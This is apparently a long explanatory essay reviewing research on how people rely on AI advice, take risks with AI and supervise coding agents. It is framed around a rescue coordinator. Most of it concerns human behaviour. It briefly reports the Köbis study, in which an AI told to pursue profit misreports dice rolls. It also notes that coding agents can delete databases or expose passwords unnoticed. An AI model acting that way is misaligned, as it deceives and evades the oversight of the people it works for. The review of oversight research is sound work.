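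In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without an AI and 6 per cent when they could consult one. In a repeat with recorded answers, they declined 44 per cent without an AI and 3 per cent with one. The next three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

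| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: advice on request, stakes repeated at each question | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

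Having money at stake made people more careful with the advice but fell far short of cancelling its effect. Calculated from the percentages, the average loss per question in the fourth experiment was under one cent without the AI and about six and a half cents with it. People were also much more confident with the AI, and in the second experiment, where nothing was at stake, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

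Someone who has never seen the film, and who knows that chatbots are often right, can reasonably take the chatbot's answer. Stronger models got most of the questions right when Marcoccia and colleagues tried them, so the experiments don't show that AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use. But the number of correct answers fell in the experiments, so the advice led some people to give up an answer they would have got right. It also lowered how much people felt they needed to know before answering. An agent that labels every sector "safe" or "hazardous" could have the same effect on the coordinator unless it can also report that the photographs are inconclusive.

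A person may agree with an adviser's decision but reject the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, separated the two. A questionnaire measured the values of 121 people, who then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because it would help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend over the years means not wearing oneself out.

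When asked which adviser they would consult, people most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40 per cent), followed by the one that matched both their values and their decision (31 per cent) and the one that matched only their decision (29 per cent). They did not show this preference on new tasks, where they had to choose an adviser without seeing its reply. They refused all three advisers more often when the AI would act for them (38 per cent of cases) than when they would only consult it on the same tasks (12 per cent).

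One explanation is that people want an adviser to show them the other side in terms they care about. Another is that some people may have picked the third adviser because they really would have stayed at home, since Park and colleagues inferred the "preferred" decision from the questionnaire. The choices were hypothetical and the dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether anybody would decide better. It does show why agreement is weak evidence that an adviser is sound. If the agent puts the school first because it is a large building, the coordinator will approve because she has heard the knocking, but the same rule may later send her crews to an empty warehouse.

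### Judging first

One remedy for over-reliance on an AI's advice is to have people make their own decision before they see the advice. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports in its summary of the evidence that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues compared several forcing designs with ordinary explanations. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

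Reducing over-reliance on an AI doesn't always improve decisions. People who commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may defend it even when it is wrong and the advice is good, an error that Campagner and colleagues link to anchoring on one's own judgement. For example, if judging first raises the coordinator's good overrides from six to eight and her bad ones from eight to ten, she overrides the AI more often but the team still gets 78 sectors right.

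The better argument for having the person judge before seeing the AI's answer is that it keeps her judgement independent. Once she has seen the label "safe", she will look at the photograph differently, and her opinion is no longer a separate check. If she writes down her judgement first, the team can tell from a disagreement that either she or the AI has missed something. The organisation also gets a record of how often she was right, which it needs to decide whether to ask her at all.

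Judging each sector before seeing the AI's advice takes as long as deciding without the AI, which is often the time the AI was supposed to save. At two minutes a sector, the coordinator would need 80 minutes for 40 sectors. She could do it only for a random sample and for the sectors where a mistake would be deadly. Judging first takes even longer when the AI gives a plan, because she would have to draw up her own search order. A quicker version, which would need testing, is to write down the first two places she would search and any fact that a good plan has to take into account. A note such as "knocking under the school" takes a few seconds to write.

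### Evidence for and against

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a different remedy in 2023, called evaluative AI. The person names the options she is considering, and the machine gives the evidence for and against each without recommending one. For the school, the agent might show that the road is open and the roof intact, but that the crack in the east wall has widened since morning. She has to weigh this evidence herself because she has no recommendation to accept without scrutiny.

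In 2024 Thao Le, Miller and two colleagues tested a version of this idea. People decided more accurately when given evidence for and against than when given a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, though they ignored it slightly more often when it would have helped. These results are encouraging, but they come from one line of work, partly by the person who proposed the idea. Broader research on explanations suggests a condition for success. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A photograph of the crack meets that condition, but a sentence about "structural indicators" doesn't. Like transparent displays, an AI can also steer people by selecting which evidence they see.

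Reading the case for and against each option takes longer as the number of options grows. This is manageable with two options for one sector, but six sectors can be searched in 720 orders, which makes too many cases for anyone to read. Evaluative AI is therefore better suited to single choices than to whole plans, unless the person first narrows down the options.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options side by side. They recognised a situation as a familiar kind, which brought to mind what to watch for, what to expect next and an action that usually works. They then imagined carrying out that action. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or considered another, and they took the first that seemed good enough. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making, and experienced people tend to decide this way.

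If Klein is right, a table of pros and cons for every option would slow an expert down and interrupt her recognition of the situation. An early recommendation would present an option before she has recognised anything. An agent that waits for her idea and then looks for problems with it would suit the way she works. For example, if she proposes sending crew 3 to the school, the agent points out that the only road out runs beneath a damaged bridge. This combines judging first with evaluative AI, although it evaluates only one option instead of 720. However, recognition depends on experience. A coordinator who has seen only two earthquakes may confidently misread the next one, so she would need the agent to suggest other explanations as well as raise objections.

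### An experiment that could settle it

No existing experiment compares a description, a recommendation and a plan while holding everything else constant. An experiment that did would give every group an AI with the same data and the same mistakes. The first group would get only a description of each sector, the second would also get a recommendation, and the third would get a complete search plan. The fourth would record its own choice before seeing the recommendation, and the fifth would get evidence for and against the options it named. The researchers would also measure how well people and the AI each decide alone.

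All groups would need the same total time. Otherwise a remedy that works by making people spend longer would look better than it is, and the researchers couldn't tell whether five more minutes without any AI would have done as much. They should use one set of cases to find out whether the person or the AI is better, and a fresh set for the comparison, so that hindsight doesn't choose the winner. In some cases the person should know something that the AI does not, as the coordinator does about the knocking. And the score should count what mistakes cost, since a search delayed by ten minutes and a crew under a wall are not equally bad. (Separate benchmarks exist for how well anyone could have relied on the advice.)

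The main obstacle is sample size. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, about the size of the loss in the 2024 meta-analysis, normally takes almost 400 people in each group. Testing each arrangement on a separate group would take about 2,000 rescue coordinators, which is unrealistic, so each coordinator would have to work through many cases under several of the arrangements.

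The rival views predict different results. If recommendations are the problem, people who get only the description should do about as well as those who get recommendations when the AI is right, and better when it is wrong. If weak judgement is the problem, no arrangement will beat the AI except in cases where the person knows something it doesn't. The coordinator should then spend her time on the radio instead of rechecking labels.

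## Whether people take more risks with an AI

A rescue coordinator who starts working with an AI agent may send crews into far more of a district even if she is no more willing to take risks than before. A simple calculation shows how large this increase can be.

In her district, 20 per cent of the sectors are hazardous. Say that entering a safe sector gains 10 points, because the crew may find survivors, entering a hazardous one loses 100, and staying out scores nothing. If *p* is the chance that a sector is hazardous, entering it gains on average

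10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Entering a sector therefore gains points on average only if *p* is below 10/110, or 9.1 per cent. Without the AI, all the sectors look alike to her, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being hazardous. Entering one would lose her 12 points on average, so she enters none.

The agent warns of 90 per cent of the hazards and gives false warnings for 10 per cent of the safe sectors. Out of 100 sectors, 74 get no warning, of which 72 are safe and 2 are hazardous. Each of these 74 sectors has a 2.7 per cent chance of being hazardous, so she enters all of them. If the agent actually misses 40 per cent of the hazards and she doesn't know, she will still enter every sector without a warning, but more of them will be hazardous.

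| | Sectors entered, of 100 | Hazardous ones among them | Chance of hazard per entry | Average points per sector in the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| AI misses 10% of hazards | 74 | 2 | 2.7% | +5.2 |
| AI misses 40% of hazards | 80 | 8 | 10% | −0.8 |

Her attitude to risk is the same in every row, but in the last row she takes gambles she would refuse if she knew the odds. The way to correct this is to tell her how often the agent misses a hazard. Urging her to be careful would not help much, because she already thinks she is being careful.

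Counting entries can also hide differences in attitude to risk. A colleague who minds losing a crew three times as much would score a hazardous entry as −300 and enter only when the chance of a hazard was below 3.2 per cent. She would still send in no crews without the AI and 74 with it.

### What an AI could change

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might take more risks with an AI, and most involve a change to a particular number in this calculation. If the agent makes a sector look safer, the coordinator lowers her estimate of *p*. She may also lower it because she feels that the AI has enhanced her abilities, even if it has given her no information about the sector.

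Shared blame reduces the loss she feels. If she expects the agent's supplier to take half the blame for an accident, a hazardous entry may feel like −50 instead of −100. She would then accept a chance of hazard of up to 16.7 per cent, although the danger to the crew is the same. Risk compensation, by contrast, begins with a real improvement in safety. Better equipment might halve the harm to a crew, and she might then give up some of that added safety by searching more dangerous places.

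Encouragement is harder to classify because it could change her attitude to risk or her estimate of the risk. If an agent keeps asking why she has stopped, she might become more willing to accept the same gamble, or she might take the question as a hint that the sector is safer than she thought.

### Better odds, real or imagined

The clearest evidence that AI advice can increase people's exposure to risk comes from Marcoccia's film questions. Once people had an AI, they seldom declined to answer these questions, even when wrong answers cost them money. They were also more confident, which suggests that they thought they were taking less risk, but the AI's advice on these questions was nearly always wrong.

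Better AI advice does not necessarily lead people to take more risks. In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder, 2022), people decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. Some received recommendations from a highly reliable AI, some from a less reliable one, and some received no recommendations. The recommendations improved performance but had only a limited effect on risk-taking. With the highly reliable AI, people became better at telling good bets from bad ones (sensitivity), but their general readiness to bet (response bias) did not change.

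The payment scheme rewarded risk-taking, and the AI's most valuable advice was to pass. The rescue calculation gives the same pattern if hazards are rare. With only 5 per cent of sectors hazardous, the coordinator would enter all 100 without an AI and expect to meet five hazards. With the agent that misses 10 per cent of hazards, she would enter only the 86 sectors without a warning and have about a 50 per cent chance of meeting a hazard. In the more dangerous district, the same agent increased her entries instead, from 0 to 74.

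Anyone who claims that AI makes people take more risks, or fewer, therefore needs to specify what those people would have done without it. Elder's experiment is good evidence that an AI's presence alone does not make people gamble. It is weaker evidence about people's attitude to risk, because the AI changed what they believed about each game, and a bet on basketball puts nobody in danger.

### Feeling enhanced

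In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) tested whether people take more risks when they merely believe that a machine has improved their thinking. They fitted each participant with an electrode cap and told them that an AI would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to help them think better. The cap recorded brain activity but never played a sound.

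The analysis covered 27 people, who played a card game once with the system supposedly on and once with it supposedly off. At the start of each round, they saw all the cards face up for a second. The computer then turned the cards over and shuffled them too fast to follow. Most cards won 10 or 30 points, but one or three of them lost 250 or 750. Players turned over one card at a time and could stop whenever they liked, so risk-taking was measured by the number of cards they turned over.

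People seemed to believe the story. Before playing, they expected to score 480 points on average with the system and 347 without it. But the effect on the number of cards they turned was uncertain, with a model estimate of 0.42 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.19 to 1.01. Villa and colleagues concluded that any difference was smaller than one card and negligible.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the paper describes coding the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes the difference between them twice the estimate. The estimate for the number of loss cards, 3.90, is likewise about half the actual difference of eight cards. The sham system may therefore have added about 0.8 of a card, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer cards to two more. The experiment is too imprecise to show whether the sham made people take more risks.

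People who expected to benefit more turned over more cards when they thought the system was on. Villa and colleagues call this expectation a necessary condition for the increase in risk-taking. That may be true, but they measured expectations instead of assigning them, so people who expected a great deal may also have tried harder to behave as they thought an enhanced person should. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, wrote in its account of the study that participants' belief in the system "made them take on greater risks", but the experiment did not establish this for the group as a whole.

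Turning over more cards would have been sensible if the system had helped people keep track of the losing ones. The study therefore measures exposure to risk, which probably changed because people perceived the risk differently. Losses may also have affected some people less. In the brain recordings, when people thought the system was off, those with high expectations responded more strongly to losing cards, but this pattern was absent when they thought it was on. With 26 usable recordings and a complicated analysis, this explanation is only a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

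### A robot that urges people on

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues tested whether a robot's encouragement leads people to take more risk. They randomly assigned 180 psychology students to play a balloon game alone, beside a robot that only gave the instructions, or beside a robot that also urged them to take more risk. The students pumped up 30 balloons on a screen, earning a penny per pump. They could collect a balloon's money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst. The encouraging robot spoke when students stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

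The median number of pumps was 23% higher with the encouraging robot than when people played alone, and the median number of bursts was 38% higher. People beside the quiet robot behaved much like those who played alone. The statistical test for pumps probably overstates the certainty of the result, because it assumes that people differ no more than random counts would. But earnings also differed significantly in a more conventional test (p = 0.01), so that assumption alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

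The encouraged students earned 1.20 times as much as those who were alone. The arithmetic of the game explains how more bursts could go with more money. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so someone who planned to stop after *n* pumps would earn on average

*n*(128 − *n*)/128 pence.

Average earnings are highest at 64 pumps. A player who usually stopped at 30 would earn an average of 23 pence per balloon. Stopping at 37 would raise that to 26 pence, although the chance of a burst would rise from 23 to 29 per cent. Encouragement helped because people had been stopping too early. A robot that persuaded them to go far past 64 would have reduced their earnings.

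Hanoch and colleagues also noticed that people who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, while people encouraged by the robot did not. The researchers suggest that encouragement stopped a burst from making people more cautious. But people beside the quiet robot did not reliably pump less after a burst either, and they took no more risk overall than people who played alone, so this can't be the whole explanation.

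It isn't clear whether the robot changed anyone's attitude to risk. After the game, the encouraged students did not rate themselves as more willing to take risks than the others, but those ratings barely correlated with the number of pumps, so they are a poor guide to how much risk people would accept in this game. The students also didn't know the odds of a burst, and they may have thought that the robot did. Hanoch and colleagues measured exposure to risk reliably enough to show that encouragement affected it, but they could not tell whether the encouraged students were more willing to take risks or believed the balloons were stronger.

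The researchers compared robots only with each other and with no robot, so a person who spoke the same lines might have had a larger effect. They also say they cannot tell whether a digital assistant on a screen would have any effect. An agent that asks the rescue coordinator "Why is crew 3 still waiting?" could encourage risk-taking even if its designers meant the question as a status request.

### Someone else to blame

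A coordinator who would never order a crew to walk under a leaning wall might tell her AI agent to "put speed first" and then approve a plan that sends the crew there. She gave no order about the wall, so if it falls, she can say that the agent chose the route.

The best evidence that delegation can make people less restrained concerns honesty. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, let people earn more money by misreporting the results of dice rolls. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could set an AI a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five chose complete honesty. Setting a general goal let them profit from false reports without making the reports themselves or explicitly asking for them.

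This makes it more plausible that people would also let an AI take risks they would not take themselves. But cheaters could gain money without facing a gamble, so the experiment did not directly measure risk attitude. It also doesn't show that people were shifting blame to a machine in particular. In experiments with written instructions, people did not always ask an AI to cheat more than they asked a human agent, so vague delegation may be enough to increase cheating, whether the agent is a person or an AI.

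Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied decisions with real financial risk. For each of ten personal loans, they gave 130 customers of a German savings bank 100 euros to invest in the loan or keep. Customers decided once without advice and again after receiving it. At least a tenth of them would have one decision carried out with real money. One group received advice from an AI and another from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was not told that an AI was involved.

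Customers followed advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker and an AI together than from the AI alone. The difference was 21.3 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points for safer ones. This may mean that people take more risks when someone else shares responsibility for the decision.

Yang and colleagues measured whether customers agreed with the adviser, not whether they invested in more of the risky loans. Following advice about a risky loan can mean not investing, so the result shows only whose advice customers relied on. The comparison also doesn't show that an AI made customers more willing to take risks, since the AI on its own was the less influential adviser. In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues measured several possible reasons for the difference in influence, including shared responsibility, and attributed it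 mainly to emotional trust.

The bank study is less artificial than the card and balloon games, but it is weak evidence for shared blame. A direct test would give everyone the same advice, but tell some people beforehand that they would have to answer for a loss and others that the adviser would. Accountability matters here because the person who approves an agent's action may not be the person it could hurt.

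### Using up added safety

In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. He estimated that, as a result, the equipment had saved almost none of the lives it should have. Some of his data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were being killed. The psychologist Gerald Wilde later proposed a general theory called risk homeostasis, which holds that people accept a certain level of risk and, when they feel safer than that, change their behaviour until the perceived risk returns to it.

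Suppose the coordinator enters 20 sectors a week, each with a 5 per cent chance of an accident, so she can expect one accident a week. A new warning system halves the chance per sector. If she still enters 20, she can expect half an accident. If she enters 30, compensation cancels half of the improvement, and if she enters 40, it cancels all of it, as Wilde's theory would predict. She can expect more accidents than before only if she enters more than 40.

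Even complete compensation may be worthwhile, because crews that make 40 searches instead of 20 may find more survivors with the same number of accidents. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on who bears the danger. Peltzman's pedestrians had not chosen to give up some of their safety so that drivers could travel faster, and the rescue crews may not have agreed to the extra searches.

Later research on seat-belt laws has mostly found that they save lives, so people do not always take enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit of a safety measure. Partial compensation is much more believable. People can notice that a car brakes well or that a system gives good warnings, and at least some of them probably take more risks as a result sometimes.

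Some evidence links driver assistance systems to riskier driving. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, reported on a four-week study of 40 drivers around Boston. Their cars had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and slows down for the car ahead, and some could also steer within a lane. On motorways and similar roads, drivers were 24 per cent more likely to exceed the speed limit when they used these systems than when they did not.

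These were real journeys, and speeding exposes drivers to serious risk. But drivers chose when to turn the systems on, and they may have done so on clear roads where they would have driven fast anyway. A driver who sets the cruise control above the limit can also keep speeding without deciding to again. The systems may have prevented some accidents by keeping a safe distance. The figure is therefore consistent with risk compensation but doesn't prove it, and it cannot show whether the journeys became more dangerous overall.

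People may also compensate by taking fewer precautions. A crew leader might stop carrying her own gas meter because the agent monitors the air. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of a similar problem, in which members of a group pay for a shared protection against disaster. If enough of them pay, everyone keeps the rest of their money; otherwise, everyone may lose everything.

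Their payoff formulas show why a helpful AI can reduce people's contributions. Suppose each member has 10 points and can contribute 1, and the chance of disaster without enough contributions is 90 per cent. If the group needs one more contribution, a member who contributes keeps 9 points, while one who refuses keeps only 1 on average. If artificial agents have already contributed enough, a member who contributes still keeps 9 points but one who refuses keeps all 10, so members no longer have a selfish reason to contribute.

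If the chance of disaster is only 5 per cent, a member who refuses to contribute keeps 9.5 points on average even when the group is one contributor short, so a selfish member has no reason to contribute with or without the agents. In the full model, where members copy others who are doing well, Terrucha and colleagues found that cooperative agents sharply reduced members' contributions when the risk was high. When it was low, the agents made groups more successful without changing how much members contributed.

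The members are simulated, so the model shows what could follow from its assumptions, not what people do. Terrucha and colleagues also describe an experiment with people that suggests the same thing. In some groups, three of the six members were AI agents that had been successful at avoiding disaster. These groups did no better than all-human groups, but the people in them kept more money on average, perhaps because they let the agents pay.

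### Choices that look like a taste for risk

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) found that people were more willing to give up a guaranteed dollar when an AI was involved. They used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains 1 dollar, and box B contains either 3 dollars or nothing. A participant may take both boxes or only box B. She hears that an AI has already predicted her choice and that box B contains the 3 dollars only if the AI predicted she would take B alone. The contents are fixed before she chooses.

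In the first of four studies, 41 of 100 people took only box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In the second study, with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent took only box B with an AI and 15 per cent did with a random process. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI.

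This doesn't necessarily show a greater appetite for gambling, because enjoying risk is no reason to take only box B. Box B alone pays 0 or 3 dollars, while both boxes together pay 1 or 4. The spread is the same, and taking both pays a dollar more whatever box B contains.

Naito and Shirado think people treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. A person might reason that if she takes only box B, the AI probably foresaw this and put the money there. If she thinks the AI is right with probability *q*, she expects 3*q* dollars from box B alone and *q* + 4(1 − *q*) dollars from both boxes. By this reasoning, taking box B alone is better only when *q* is above two-thirds.

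On average, people with an AI estimated its accuracy at about 62 per cent, slightly too low for taking only box B to pay off. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates, so beliefs about accuracy cannot explain the choices by themselves. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how confident they are that they will act as they had anticipated. People who took only box B reported a greater preference for risk, but this correlation was exploratory and doesn't show that the AI increased that preference.

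The effect also occurred with human predictors. In a third study with everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, people made the choice equivalent to taking one box in 27 per cent of cases with an AI predictor and 37 per cent with a human expert, compared with 11 per cent when nobody had made a prediction. These experiments are large and carefully controlled, but they measure how people reason about a prediction of their own behaviour, so they are poor evidence about whether a coordinator would send a crew into a building that might be unsafe.

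Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, used a task that looks more like command. Twenty-six people played a naval battle game in which they divided five aircraft between attack and defence over seven minutes. One AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many for attack. The results of a decision often became clear only after players had made several more.

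Players shifted more towards defensive strategies in the game after a heavy defeat than in the game after a clear victory (p = 0.043). The difference was not significant after milder defeats and victories (p = 0.135). Parakh and Feigh describe the shift as loss-averse, but a player who has just lost badly has also learned that the enemy is dangerous, and may think attacking is riskier than before. The strategy labels describe how much players exposed their aircraft and do not isolate their attitude to a gamble with known odds.

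Players often became cautious about the wrong thing. After a defeat, they frequently delayed their attack and kept the same defence, even though their results depended more on when they sent aircraft to defend than on when they attacked. A coordinator could make a similar mistake after a gas explosion injures a crew. If the explosion happened because the agent's gas alarm threshold was too high, she might delay every search by an hour, which would feel prudent but leave the next crew exposed to the same fault.

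All the players in Parakh and Feigh's study had AI advisers, so the study cannot show whether the advisers made players bolder or more cautious than they would have been alone. Loft's participants checked their decision aid more often when a mistake had worse consequences for them, which suggests that high stakes can make people more careful with automation.

### An experiment that separates the explanations

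These studies show that advice and encouragement can change how much risk people are exposed to. None of them clearly shows that an AI changed anyone's attitude to risk, because people's beliefs about the odds could have changed at the same time. In the most natural tasks, driving and investing, researchers had the least control over those beliefs or did not measure risk-taking directly.

To measure attitude to risk, an experimenter could tell people the exact chance of a hazard in each sector, from 1 to 25 per cent, and keep the points at +10 and −100. She would record the highest chance at which each person still entered, with and without the AI. If this limit stayed at about 9 per cent but the person entered more sectors with the AI in the ordinary task, the likely reason would be better or worse information. If the limit rose to 15 per cent with the AI when everyone knew and believed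 the odds, the AI would have changed something besides perceived risk.

Separate groups could then test the possible causes:

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perceived risk | what people know about the AI's error rate, with the same warnings | entries follow people's own estimates of the hazard |
| Feeling enhanced | whether people believe that a sham system sharpens their judgement | entries rise when judgement could help, but not when the odds are stated |
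| Encouragement | whether the AI urges people on, without adding information | people accept a higher stated chance of hazard |
| Shared blame | who has to answer for a loss, with the same advice | people accept a higher chance when somebody else will answer for it |
| Risk compensation | whether equipment reduces the real loss from 100 to 50 | entries rise with the equipment, even without an AI |

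The experimenter should ask people to estimate the hazard before each choice, even when she has told them what it is, to check that they believe her. She should also include groups that get the same warnings or encouragement from a human adviser. Otherwise, she could mistake an effect of advice in general for an effect of AI.

In most laboratory games, people bear the losses from their own choices, whereas the rescue coordinator's choices put the crews at risk. Some participants should therefore choose for another participant, who loses real money when an entry goes wrong. If the AI leads people to accept a higher chance of hazard only when someone else bears the loss, tests in which people gamble with their own money would miss the danger to the crews.

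## Whether people can supervise agents that plan and act

Suppose the rescue coordinator lets her agent send out the crews as well as plan the search. She could approve each dispatch before it goes out, or let the agent work and step in only when something looks wrong. With 40 dispatches a shift, the second option leaves her far more time for the radio. But a crew may already be walking towards the leaning wall by the time she notices the order.

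Programmers now face this choice every day. A coding agent reads a program's files, works out what to change, edits the code and runs commands on the programmer's computer, so it covers all four stages of automation. Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, requires approval before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval.

People who let an agent run and watch for exceptions may have learned to spend less attention on harmless steps and to recognize signs of trouble. Or they may have stopped paying attention, and interrupting occasionally lets them feel that they are still supervising. What matters most is whether they step in when the agent is going wrong.

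### What usage records can show

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the company analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. New users of Claude Code put it on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

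At first sight, this supports the idea that supervision is a skill. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting is their main way to stop the agent. If experienced users had stopped watching, they would probably interrupt less.

The same figures are also consistent with experienced users paying less attention, because a refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose that in 100 turns a new user refuses six requests and interrupts five times, while an experienced user refuses nothing and interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts more but steps in less often overall, nine times instead of eleven. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set longer tasks, which leave more time in each turn for something to go wrong.

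The records don't show how many turns needed an interruption either. A user who interrupts nine faulty turns in 100 has caught all but one if ten went wrong, but has missed 21 if 30 did. Some interruptions may have nothing to do with errors, since people also change their minds.

Anthropic said automatic approval rose gradually and thought this suggested that trust was building steadily, but noted that some users may just have been adjusting the default settings to their taste. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair. Interruptions nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run without interrupting. Whether that trust is deserved depends on what happened in those turns.

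### Checking the code but not the actions

A coding agent can do harm that doesn't appear in the code it delivers, such as deleting a database with one command or exposing a password by reading a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 203 developers how they checked an agent's code and, separately, how they handled its requests to act.

Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

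The 61 per cent includes anyone who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without a close look, whether that was web access or letting the agent read passwords. For single types, the share of all respondents who often did so ranged from 21 per cent for secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for internet access and outside tools. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be reasonable, so the 61 per cent is not a rate of negligence.

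Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with skilled supervision, since a skilled supervisor would presumably give an agent less freedom where mistakes do more harm. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2 per cent. This doesn't show that developers ignored the stakes, because much of the remaining variation may come from each developer adjusting autonomy to the activity in their own way. But it does suggest that personal habit matters a good deal.

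Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to review the agents' permission requests less closely. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve at least one type of action without close review (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

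Other answers support the more favourable view. Fifty-seven per cent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction (65 per cent), while only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Spotting a misunderstood task requires some grasp of both the task and the agent's work, so these developers were probably doing more than clicking.

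Most developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

These findings depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit. The survey also can't show whether people who approve requests with little scrutiny make up for it by catching errors as they watch the agent work. Measuring that requires knowing where the errors are.

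### Errors that do not announce themselves

Managing by exception works only if people can recognize the exceptions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and controlled what the coding agent delivered. Its code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

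Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| How far participants got | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
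| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the two remaining defects without a targeted check.)

In one task, for example, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Many participants ran general checks or asked the agent to review its own work, which did not test the part that was wrong. In five cases, they saw evidence of the error but misread it. Similarly, people who reviewed a browser agent's trace accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable.

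These people checked, but often in the wrong place, so "inattention" doesn't quite describe what went wrong. A manager who counted their checks would have thought them diligent. They felt they had supervised, but that feeling wasn't a good guide to whether the code worked.

Knowing how to program seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with agents was not associated with success, though it should have been if people learned to supervise agents simply by using them. The groups were small (six beginners and seven advanced programmers), and participants rated their own ability, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if it holds up, the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge would also make programmers worse at supervising agents.

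Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had turned out. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing these results and 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they made better choices about what to check and understood what they found better. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Real work also seldom provides such prompt feedback, because a silent defect may take months to cause trouble.

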